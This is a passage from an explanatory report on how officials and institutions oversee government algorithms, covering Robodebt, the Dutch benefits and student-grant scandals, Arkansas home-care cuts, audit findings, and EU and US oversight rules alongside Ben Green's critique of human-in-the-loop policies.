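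Often neither the caseworkers nor the data team has enough evidence alone to detect a fault. Suppose five caseworkers in different offices each meet one claimant whom the tool refused because of an old address. Each corrects the case and gives it no further thought. The data team sees five overrides among thousands and has no reason to examine them. If the caseworkers had entered "old address" as the reason, the team could have searched the other refusals for the same fault, including those of people who never complained.

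## Who discovered known failures and what happened next

Entering "old address" in a file helps only if somebody reads the entry and has the system changed. In some of the best-documented scandals involving government algorithms, officials noticed the fault and objected in writing, but the system kept running for years.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government ran a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the fortnightly income people had reported with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. It then reclaimed any benefits above what someone with that average income would have been entitled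 to.

Suppose Ben earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other half. He correctly reported no income while unemployed. His employer reported A$26,000 for the whole year, and the software divided this by the year's 26 fortnights. It then treated Ben as if he had failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt without other evidence.

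Officials had used the same tax data before, but only to decide which files to examine. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting each person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. In late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 letters a week, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people got in touch, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those the online system had dealt with.

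The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government collected about A$751 million of this.

### Five years of warnings

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand documents and question witnesses, reported in July 2023. It found that people had objected to averaging before the scheme began and for as long as it ran.

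| When | Who objected | Whom they told | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 and January 2015 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy | Human Services | The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | Her supervisor and an internal help desk | Averaging continued |
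| Early 2017 | Taylor again | The head of Human Services | Averaging continued |
| By mid-2018 | Members of the administrative appeals tribunal | Human Services, in rulings on individual debts | The department corrected only those debts |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Social Services | The advice remained a draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer | The government | It stopped raising debts from averages alone in November |

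Taylor noticed the fault in the files she handled. She wrote in an email that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Unlike the faults in the Dutch probation score, this one was visible in individual files, because a payslip was enough to show that an average was wrong. The software also made the same mistake for everyone with uneven earnings, so a front-line official could work out the system's fault from a few cases.

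In 2017 Taylor emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, because she feared that Campbell was being misled about how much the process had changed. Taylor retired in July 2017, more than two years before the government gave up averaging. The Royal Commission later gave her special praise for her testimony and the email, according to The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten*.

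Other front-line staff told the Royal Commission anonymously that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023, *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*). They wrote these accounts after the scheme had become a scandal, so the accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails of what staff knew at the time.

### How the objections got lost

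The early legal objections disappeared as the proposal moved towards cabinet. In February 2015, a briefing still told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, the draft submission said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

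The department had another opportunity to check the scheme in January 2017, when newspapers were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts. Karen Harfield, the manager in charge of the rollout, suggested declaring a major incident so that the department could check whether the scheme's assumptions still held. According to her testimony, her superior angrily rejected the idea and told her to do as she was told. The same day, an email in Harfield's name defended averaging as a method that had existed since at least 1981. Specialists had drafted the email, and Harfield knew almost nothing about averaging.

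Barry Jackson, the department's acting head that week, had a background in property and procurement. When his staff told him that the department had always used averaging, he asked what legal authority it had to do so. Department lawyers began work on an answer as a "top priority", while their most senior specialist in social security law was on leave. Jackson asked a better question than many people who knew the field, perhaps because he was not used to the practice. Expertise can help people recognise a fault, as it did for Taylor, but people who have long used a method can also stop questioning it.

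The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation that month. Social Services provided a new in-house opinion that accepted averaging as a last resort but cited no law or court ruling. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the critical opinion from 2014. They said Human Services had since changed the process so that people could correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always allowed corrections.

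The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to Macdonald, Wilson had herself raised concerns about averaging in January 2015. The commission reached its findings against Wilson and Withnell on the balance of probabilities, and judged there was too little admissible evidence for criminal charges. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Campbell, of corrupt conduct.

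In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts from the available information. Ministers and officials then cited the report whenever someone questioned the scheme. An outside inspector who relies on an agency's explanations can therefore make a faulty system harder to challenge.

### Correcting the case to save the system

People who appealed to the tribunal sometimes won because an average could not prove what they had earned. Human Services then recalculated their debts from other evidence, as the tribunal had ordered, but kept using averages for everyone else. If it disagreed with the rulings, it should have referred them to Social Services to consider an appeal, which could have settled the question for all recipients. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument had succeeded.

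The department tried something similar when a recipient named Masterton took it to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers told the department that averaging could not establish her debt. It recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend the method and get a ruling. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, as the lawyers had suggested. Because of his advice, the government settled another case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and the court declared, five years after the first legal warning, that averaged tax data was not enough to establish a debt.

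Compensation has taken longer still. The court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, on top of refunds. Documents the Royal Commission released later supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, Beach replaced the 2021 settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million more.

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) found that 12 of the 16 current and former officials it investigated had broken the public service's code of conduct, with 97 breaches between them. Campbell's 12 breaches included failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints (The New Daily, 2024). The Commission noted that almost all of those investigated had failed to challenge the status quo, and too few had checked that promised assurances were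 delivered. They were not a representative sample of the department's staff, because agencies and the Royal Commission had selected them for suspected misconduct. The taskforce also acknowledged that some people involved in the scheme had identified problems and passed them on.

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the points where warnings were lost. They include a way for managers to review and answer feedback from front-line staff, a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to senior officials, and the publication of such rulings. An agency that leaves legal advice in draft would have to record its reasons within three months. Officials would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. None of these measures guarantees that a manager who receives a warning will act on it. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least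 in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services.

### The memo in the Dutch benefits office

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also involved an early internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the tax authority's benefits office, wrote a memo about roughly 300 families who had used the same childminding agency. The office had stopped their benefits on suspicion of fraud without properly establishing what each family had done. Palmen concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

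Palmen could reach this conclusion from the files and a recent court ruling. Her memo did not cover the risk model that helped the office choose which applications to check. Finding out how that model treated nationality required examining its design and data. The Dutch data protection authority did this and reported in July 2020 that the office had used nationality unlawfully, including as a factor in the model.

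The Dutch courts were slower to help than the Australian tribunal. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted a strict reading of the law, under which parents could lose the entire benefit for failing to pay a small part of the childcare costs. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation in August 2017, but the government agreed to broad redress only after years of pressure from parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament. A parliamentary committee described the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people.

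Much of the harm came from decisions that officials made after the risk model had selected a family. This is easy to overlook because the model has become the best-known part of the story. A fairer model would have spared some families an investigation, but officials could still have demanded back a whole year's benefit over a minor error.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses could see an algorithm's results but could not explain them. The state pays for carers who help disabled people with washing, eating and other daily tasks. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgement to recommend a number of hours of care. The state's human services department then began entering the nurses' answers to a long questionnaire into an algorithm, which sorted people into categories, each with a fixed number of hours.

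Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When she asked for an explanation, the nurse could only refer to the computer. Dobbs and others turned to Legal Aid of Arkansas, where the lawyer Kevin De Liban took the state to court.

The lawsuits forced the state to explain its calculations, which revealed two coding errors. The software supplier had used a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes. The state also found that the program handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. A nurse might have suspected an error from a case like Dobbs's, but the rules could also cut hours as their designers had intended, so she would have had to trace the calculation to tell the difference.

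In May 2018, more than two years after the change, a state judge ordered the department to stop using the algorithm. He ruled that the department had not given the public proper notice of the new method and a chance to comment on it. The ruling did not rest on the coding errors, so the department might have won despite them if it had met those requirements.

De Liban has since co-written a guide to human oversight of benefits systems in *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025). It recommends involving benefit recipients in deciding whether to adopt a system and how to design and oversee it. The Arkansas case supports this advice, because recipients experienced the cuts before anyone had identified the errors. But the guide says that research on what oversight should look like in practice is scarce, and its recommendations draw partly on its authors' experience of challenging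 such systems.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012, the education agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose whose address to check. Students received a higher risk score if they were young, in vocational education, or registered at an address close to their parents' home. The profile did not use ethnicity, but all three factors can be proxies for it.

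Lawyers who represented students accused of cheating noticed that almost all their clients had a migration background. In June 2023, a group of Dutch news organisations compiled the lawyers' experiences and published the pattern. The minister responsible stopped the use of the profile about eleven years after it began.

The lawyers' clients were not a random sample of the students DUO had checked, so their backgrounds could not prove that the profile was biased. Some groups of students may have been more likely to contest a decision or choose these lawyers. Later investigations compared DUO's records with population statistics and confirmed that DUO had checked students with a migration background disproportionately often. The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination and later decided to repay the students affected.

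A DUO inspector visiting one address at a time could not make such a comparison, but the agency could have arranged one at any time. The lawyers could suspect a problem without access to the profile because they met people from many separate cases with the same experience.

### Failure to notice and failure to listen

These cases call for different remedies. DUO needed to compare groups, and training inspectors to read individual files more carefully would not have provided that comparison. Arkansas's nurses needed to see how the software had reached its result. Taylor and Palmen already had enough evidence and had drawn the right conclusion, so a better explanation of the system or more training would have changed little unless their superiors acted.

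The best evidence that an agency failed to listen is a written warning from before the scandal that identified the fault and reached someone who could correct it. Complaints that a system is slow or unpopular do not meet this standard, and neither do memories first recorded years later. By this standard, Human Services failed to listen to Taylor. The student-grant case, from what is publicly known, looks more like a failure to notice, although an agency that never tests for bias is partly to blame for not noticing it.

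Officials can also stop noticing faults if nobody responds to their reports. An official who reports the same fault three times without an answer has little reason to report it again. Her colleagues may learn not to look for faults, because finding one brings extra work and no result. A manager who sees few reports may then believe the system works well.

### Why agencies cancel systems

Two studies have looked for patterns across a larger number of cases. *Automating Public Services* (2022), by the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, documents 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Some agencies stopped using a system because they doubted that it worked. Others faced lawsuits, critical press reports, protests or objections from politicians, often several at once.

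Nari Johnson and colleagues, in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), analysed 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of actual or possible harm. They identified six phases:

1. discovery of the harm
2. diagnosis of its cause
3. dissemination of the findings
4. dialogue with the organisation
5. a decision to stop
6. the "death" of the algorithm

The phases can repeat, and their order can vary. In Robodebt, lawyers diagnosed the problem before the scheme started, but the harm became widely known only in late 2016, and the government's decision came three years later. In Arkansas, people found the harm first and diagnosed the coding errors only during litigation.

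The two studies show that agencies can abandon systems for many reasons, and that technical evidence of an error is often not enough to make them do so. The studies cannot show which kind of pressure works best, because researchers would also need to examine comparable systems that stayed in use despite lawsuits or protests. An agency may also cancel a sound system because it costs too much or has become politically embarrassing, so a cancellation doesn't prove that the system was faulty.

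### Faults that leave no scandal

Both studies depend largely on cases that became public. If a caseworker reports an error and a programmer fixes it the next day, there is no lawsuit or inquiry for researchers to find. In the Home Office pilot, specialists withdrew faulty asylum interview summaries before they reached a caseworker, and outsiders know about them only because the ministry published an evaluation.

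An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 200 government algorithms each have one serious fault. Staff notice 120 of the faults and miss the other 80. Their agencies quietly repair 100 of the 120 and ignore the other 20. Journalists and courts later expose half of the 100 unrepaired faults.

| | All faults | Faults that became scandals |
|---|---|---|
| Staff noticed, and the agency repaired it | 100 | 0 |
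| Staff noticed, and the agency ignored them | 20 | 10 |
| No one inside noticed | 80 | 40 |
| Share that staff noticed | 60% | 20% |

Someone who studied only the 50 scandals would conclude that staff miss four out of five serious faults and that agencies act on no warnings, since they acted on none of the ten in those cases. Overall, staff miss two out of five serious faults, and agencies acted on 100 of 120 warnings. The scandals give a worse picture because a fault that an agency repairs in time does not become a scandal.

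The selection can also make officials look better than they are, because it leaves out faults that neither staff nor outsiders have found, such as the remaining 40 in the example. The faults in the Dutch probation score would have stayed undiscovered if the inspectorate had not read its code. Scandals in which officials ignored a warning may also be easier to uncover, because journalists and inquiries can find an email or memo. Famous cases show how warnings fail, but not how often officials notice faults or how often agencies respond.

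### What auditors find

An audit office can examine algorithms that have not caused a scandal. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses that created risks such as poor control over the algorithm's performance, undetected bias or unauthorised access. The police, for example, did not check for bias in the system they used to predict where crimes would happen.

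The auditors examined whether agencies had controls that would prevent or reveal a problem. Six out of nine is a worrying result, but it does not mean that six algorithms were giving wrong answers. An algorithm can give good results without these controls, but nobody would know if it stopped. The auditors had also chosen the nine, so the proportion may not hold for Dutch government algorithms in general.

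The court's more recent examination of another police system, iTrechter, shows ordinary corrections more clearly. iTrechter compares data from number-plate cameras along Dutch roads and from other sensors with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a vehicle matches a profile, officers receive a "hit" and decide from experience whether to follow it up. A hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers, so they must first observe other suspicious behaviour. The auditors examined how the system is used by one team that works mainly on motorways.

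The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit's report on the justice ministry, covers 48 possible risks and concludes that the police control most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. The officers often discuss the profiles with the people who build them, who then correct errors quickly. If the police notice that a profile wrongly picks out a particular group, they try to narrow it. Such corrections rarely make the news, and they show that officials who use an algorithm can help improve it when its builders listen.

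But these corrections depend on what officers happen to notice. The police do not record what hits lead to for the profiles this team uses, so they cannot calculate how many hits officers follow up or how many of those produce a result. An officer may remember the stop that uncovered a crime and forget the many that found nothing. If a profile produces more unjustified stops for one group than for another, the team's discussions may never reveal it.

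The procedure for approving profiles reduces the risk of direct discrimination but does not address indirect discrimination, which can occur when innocent members of a group often behave in the way a profile describes. The police had also not carried out the legally required data protection assessment for iTrechter, and for some profiles they had not adequately explained why they needed the data.

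Some known problems also remain unsolved. The software is outdated and could fail beyond repair, and the police have intended to replace it for five years. The Algemene Rekenkamer identified the missing records and the overdue replacement, but its auditors could not work out how often the system had been right because the police had not kept the results.

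## What the law expects of human overseers

European and American rules require human oversight of many government algorithms. They describe what overseers should understand and have the power to do, but none of the main rules sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or explicitly requires agencies to measure the share they do catch.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that agencies use for benefits, hiring, policing and asylum. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, override a recommendation and stop the system.

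A developer can build in a stop button, but no design guarantees that the overseer will know when to press it. Dutch probation officers were free to override OxRec, but they could not have learned from their files that it was faulty.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where governments are most likely to use such systems.

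Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think that a system endangers people's safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities. A duty like this would have made it harder for the Dutch probation service to keep using OxRec for seven months after learning of its faults. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They have to describe the planned human oversight in the assessment, but they don't have to provide evidence that it works.

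None of these three articles applies yet. The EU postponed them through the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments that, according to the law firm Garrigues, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) give the new dates.

| Date | Systems that must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New high-risk systems in fields such as benefits, employment and migration, and older ones that change substantially after this date |
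| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI covered by EU product safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if they have not changed |
| 31 December 2030 | AI in certain large EU databases, such as those for border control |

A benefits agency that bought a risk model in 2025 may have until August 2030 to comply. A substantial change to the model would make the duties apply sooner, which gives the agency a reason to put off major improvements.

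The Omnibus weakened a duty that was already in force. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, and now only have to support staff in developing that knowledge. Orrick reports that the Omnibus also gives organisations a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. That could help agencies compare groups, but they would still lack any data that people never provided.

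### When a decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to algorithms based on simple rules as well as to AI. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a benefit. An agency can avoid this restriction by having an official make the decision, so the article's effect depends largely on how much that official has to contribute.

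In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates people's creditworthiness and sends the scores to banks. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), explains that the court found that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in what the recipient decides. A document published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025) points out that this holds even when a human makes the final decision.

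Agencies often cannot tell whether an official relied decisively on a score. The Dutch probation service, for example, did not record what its officers thought before they saw the score. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), cautiously suggests that if officials rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as though it were making the decisions itself. The paper is not a legal interpretation, and it does not specify how much reliance is too much.

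The Dutch data protection authority has tried to define when human involvement is meaningful. It consulted the public on a draft in March 2025 and published its guidance that July. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draws on earlier guidelines, research, court decisions and the experience of the authority's own staff. European regulators had already said in 2018 that the person reviewing a decision must have the competence and authority to change it and must consider all the relevant information.

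The authority has also dealt with algorithms that, like the one in Anna's case, only select people for a check. In its advice of October 2024, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that agencies may do this without a specific law, under certain conditions. A letter from Mur (2025), a member of its board, lists four:

1. The agency has investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination.
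2. It checks regularly whether discrimination occurs all the same.
3. Being selected has no significant consequences until a human has meaningfully intervened.
4. Selection does not automatically have other significant consequences.

An agency could therefore flag Anna's request, but it could not refuse the request based on the flag alone. The first two conditions make the agency, not the official who handles her file, responsible for finding discrimination.

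The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), whose benefits office was at the centre of the childcare scandal, has had trouble meeting these standards. It says the authority criticised it for not regularly checking for discrimination. The authority also found that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration could not show that it was.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that Article 22 and Article 14 overlook how much human involvement can vary. It distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single action at the end, and more involved interaction. An official who clicks "approve" and one who calls Anna and asks for her tenancy agreement are both "in the loop", but only the second has a chance to learn that the flag was wrong.

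### High-impact AI in the United States

American federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It does not bind states or counties. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the income averaging in Robodebt would not have counted as AI. The preamble to the EU's AI Act contains a similar exclusion.

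The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including predicting reoffending, assessing immigration risks and detecting benefit fraud. An agency can rebut this presumption in writing.

An agency must test a high-impact AI system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these measures or stop using the system. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks or seriously obstruct critical work.

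Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But if an official reaches her own judgment, the AI's output may no longer be a principal basis for the decision. Agencies and their critics disagree about when an output stops being a principal basis.

Much of the dispute concerns the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which enforces immigration law. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward accuses the department of using human review to avoid the high-impact label. One of her examples is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. DHS considers the tower lower-impact because it "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect.

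Froude replies that the alerts determine where agents go. This is a strong point, because agents can check the people the tower flags but not those it misses. Her broader claim that nobody can review an output without being influenced by it is less useful for classifying tools. Some influence is almost unavoidable, and the memorandum's test is whether the output was a principal basis for the decision.

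FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that DHS lowered the classification of several tools in July 2026. The department justified one change by saying that a visa database with facial recognition was an advanced search function whose outputs were not a principal basis for any decision. It gave no reason for reclassifying a mobile identity tool used by travellers, and it deleted the risk management information it had previously published about that tool. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department has not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

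The share of tools that agencies label high-impact varies widely, from 59 percent at the Department of Veterans Affairs to 23 percent at DHS and less than 1 percent at the health department (two of nearly 450), according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* These agencies do different work, so the figures alone do not prove that any of them has misclassified its tools.

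A change to DHS rules makes the high-impact classification more important. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that DHS used to require human oversight whenever AI contributed to significant or final decisions, but now requires it only for high-impact uses. DHS can therefore classify a tool as not high-impact because a human reviews its output, and its directive then no longer requires that review. The department still prohibits arrests, searches and refusals of benefits based solely on AI output.

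The federal personnel office has proposed a more precise test for hiring. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), says that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. The official should be able to reach the same conclusion from the original documents. If she only repeats the AI's reasons in the file, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact.

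This distinction is sensible, but paperwork is weak evidence of independent judgement. An official who accepts the AI summary's conclusion and then looks for passages in the application to support it might produce the same file as a colleague who read the application first. To tell the two apart, the agency would have to test what officials do when the summary is wrong.

### Ben Green's case against human oversight policies

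The disputes over DHS resemble a problem that the researcher Ben Green described several years earlier. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents and found three approaches.

| What the documents call for | Number | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the limits |
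| Human discretion | 14 | People often override the wrong recommendations |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Authority, explanations and training do not reliably help people catch errors |

The numbers do not measure how common each approach is worldwide, because Green searched for relevant documents instead of drawing a random sample. Ten of the documents concern American risk tools that he chose because they were controversial. The survey also predates M-25-21 and the final version of the AI Act.

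Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, reject good ones and give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Police in London, for instance, believed matches from a facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were correct. He adds that monitoring an algorithm can be harder than making the decision alone, because agencies often adopt algorithms that predict better than the people who must check them.

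Green also criticises the idea that frequent overrides show that oversight is working. Some regulators' guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But he argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides to be safe, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Green's second claim is that human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because there is no reason to use the score if it may never change a sentence, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not resolve doubts about the score's quality.

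Kupor's test for hiring has a similar problem. If an official would always reach the same conclusion without the AI, the AI does not improve her decisions. It could still save her time by finding the relevant documents, but she would lose some of that time by reading the whole application herself.

Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the people who choose an algorithm to those who use it. After facial recognition led to a Black man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and approved such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who trusted it.

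The evidence for this second claim is mainly examples, and front-line staff are not always blamed. The Robodebt investigations faulted senior officials, but that scheme had removed human checks from most cases, so there were few front-line decisions to blame. The DHS dispute more closely matches Green's concern about false reassurance, because there the presence of a human can exempt a tool from other safeguards.

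### Evidence first, then public approval

Green proposes replacing reliance on the officials who use an algorithm with institutional oversight, which would check whether and how an agency uses one. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in a written report before adopting it for important decisions. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited. For other uses, the decision would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the task requires individual judgement.

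| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | Humans decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it first on lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use the algorithm. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how those professionals respond to the algorithm, for example by checking for racial differences in their overrides.

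The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For federal and state agencies, he suggests a procedure like the one for new regulations, in which an agency publishes its plan and responds to public comments. Arkansas skipped a step like this before introducing its home-care algorithm.

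Current rules include parts of this proposal. M-25-21 requires testing before use and a review of the impact assessment by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The AI Act requires public bodies to send the results of their rights assessments to a supervisory authority. Neither requires a test of whether officials catch the system's errors, and neither gives the public or an elected body a veto.

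### How well the argument holds up

Much of Green's evidence comes from experiments with lay people, who may lack the knowledge and motivation of trained officials. He therefore calls for tests with the professionals concerned. Later studies have not established that professionals do better, since wrong advice also misled the Los Angeles caseworkers and the clinicians who used a biased model.

Some experts do correct errors or use algorithms well. Green mentions the Allegheny screeners only briefly and contrasts them with a study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. The Colorado trial, in which teams with a risk score seem to have protected children better, came after his article. Both cases count against the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they fit his proposal to allow human oversight wherever evidence shows that it works. His argument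 therefore supports a rule about who must provide that evidence better than it supports a general conclusion about what people can do.

The Colorado trial's evidence came from real families, whereas Green would require laboratory results before an agency uses an algorithm. Laboratory results may not predict how people behave at work, so a small randomised pilot, publicly approved in advance, would be a reasonable way to collect better evidence without committing the agency to the algorithm.

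Human review can also protect people whose circumstances the designers did not foresee. The EDPS paper criticises many assumptions about oversight but calls human judgement essential in exceptional situations, provided the reviewer has enough time and a suitable interface. Green agrees that agencies should not simply remove human oversight. His proposal keeps humans in charge where individual judgement matters, and is more likely to remove the algorithm than the human.

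The protection is weaker for decisions that seem to need little judgement. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make these, with humans supervising at most. Unusual cases occur among these decisions too, such as a claimant whose old address is still in the government's database. A right to human review afterwards would help some people, but Green notes that many lack the knowledge or means to use it and may suffer harm while they wait.

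Green's proposal also sets a higher standard for algorithms than for the people they would assist. If an agency cannot show that an algorithm improves decisions, officials continue without it, even if their own decisions are poor. The bail judges, most of whom did worse than their algorithm, might have done no better without it. Green replies that an agency can improve its decisions in other ways, but the agency would not have to provide comparable evidence to leave its decisions as they are.

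The value of public approval depends on the information given to the people approving. Green would require access to the source code and training data, which might have exposed the faults in the Dutch probation score. That access would not have stopped officials from leaving a legal problem out of the Robodebt proposal to the Australian cabinet.

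## The staff, data and tests that oversight needs

The AI Act does not specify how much training, authority or support overseers need. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a more concrete standard. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold:

- causal power: she can change the system or its effects
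- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, the risk and what would reduce it
- self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or distracted person may not manage
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk

Anna's official has causal power over her payment as long as his overrides take effect. If a supervisor routinely reversed them, overriding would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. His epistemic access is incomplete, because his screen doesn't show that the address raised the score. If he has to close 80 files a day, he has six minutes for each and may be unable to concentrate on the last twenty. If his bonus depends on closing them, he may not want to look for errors.

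A measure that strengthens one condition for oversight can weaken another. Officials who must justify their overrides may read files more carefully, but they may also accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid writing a justification. Combined duties can also conflict, as they may for a personnel manager who must both invite the most promising candidates and correct unfair rankings.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because that depends on the task. They also did not test whether people who meet the four conditions catch more errors, so an agency still has to measure that.

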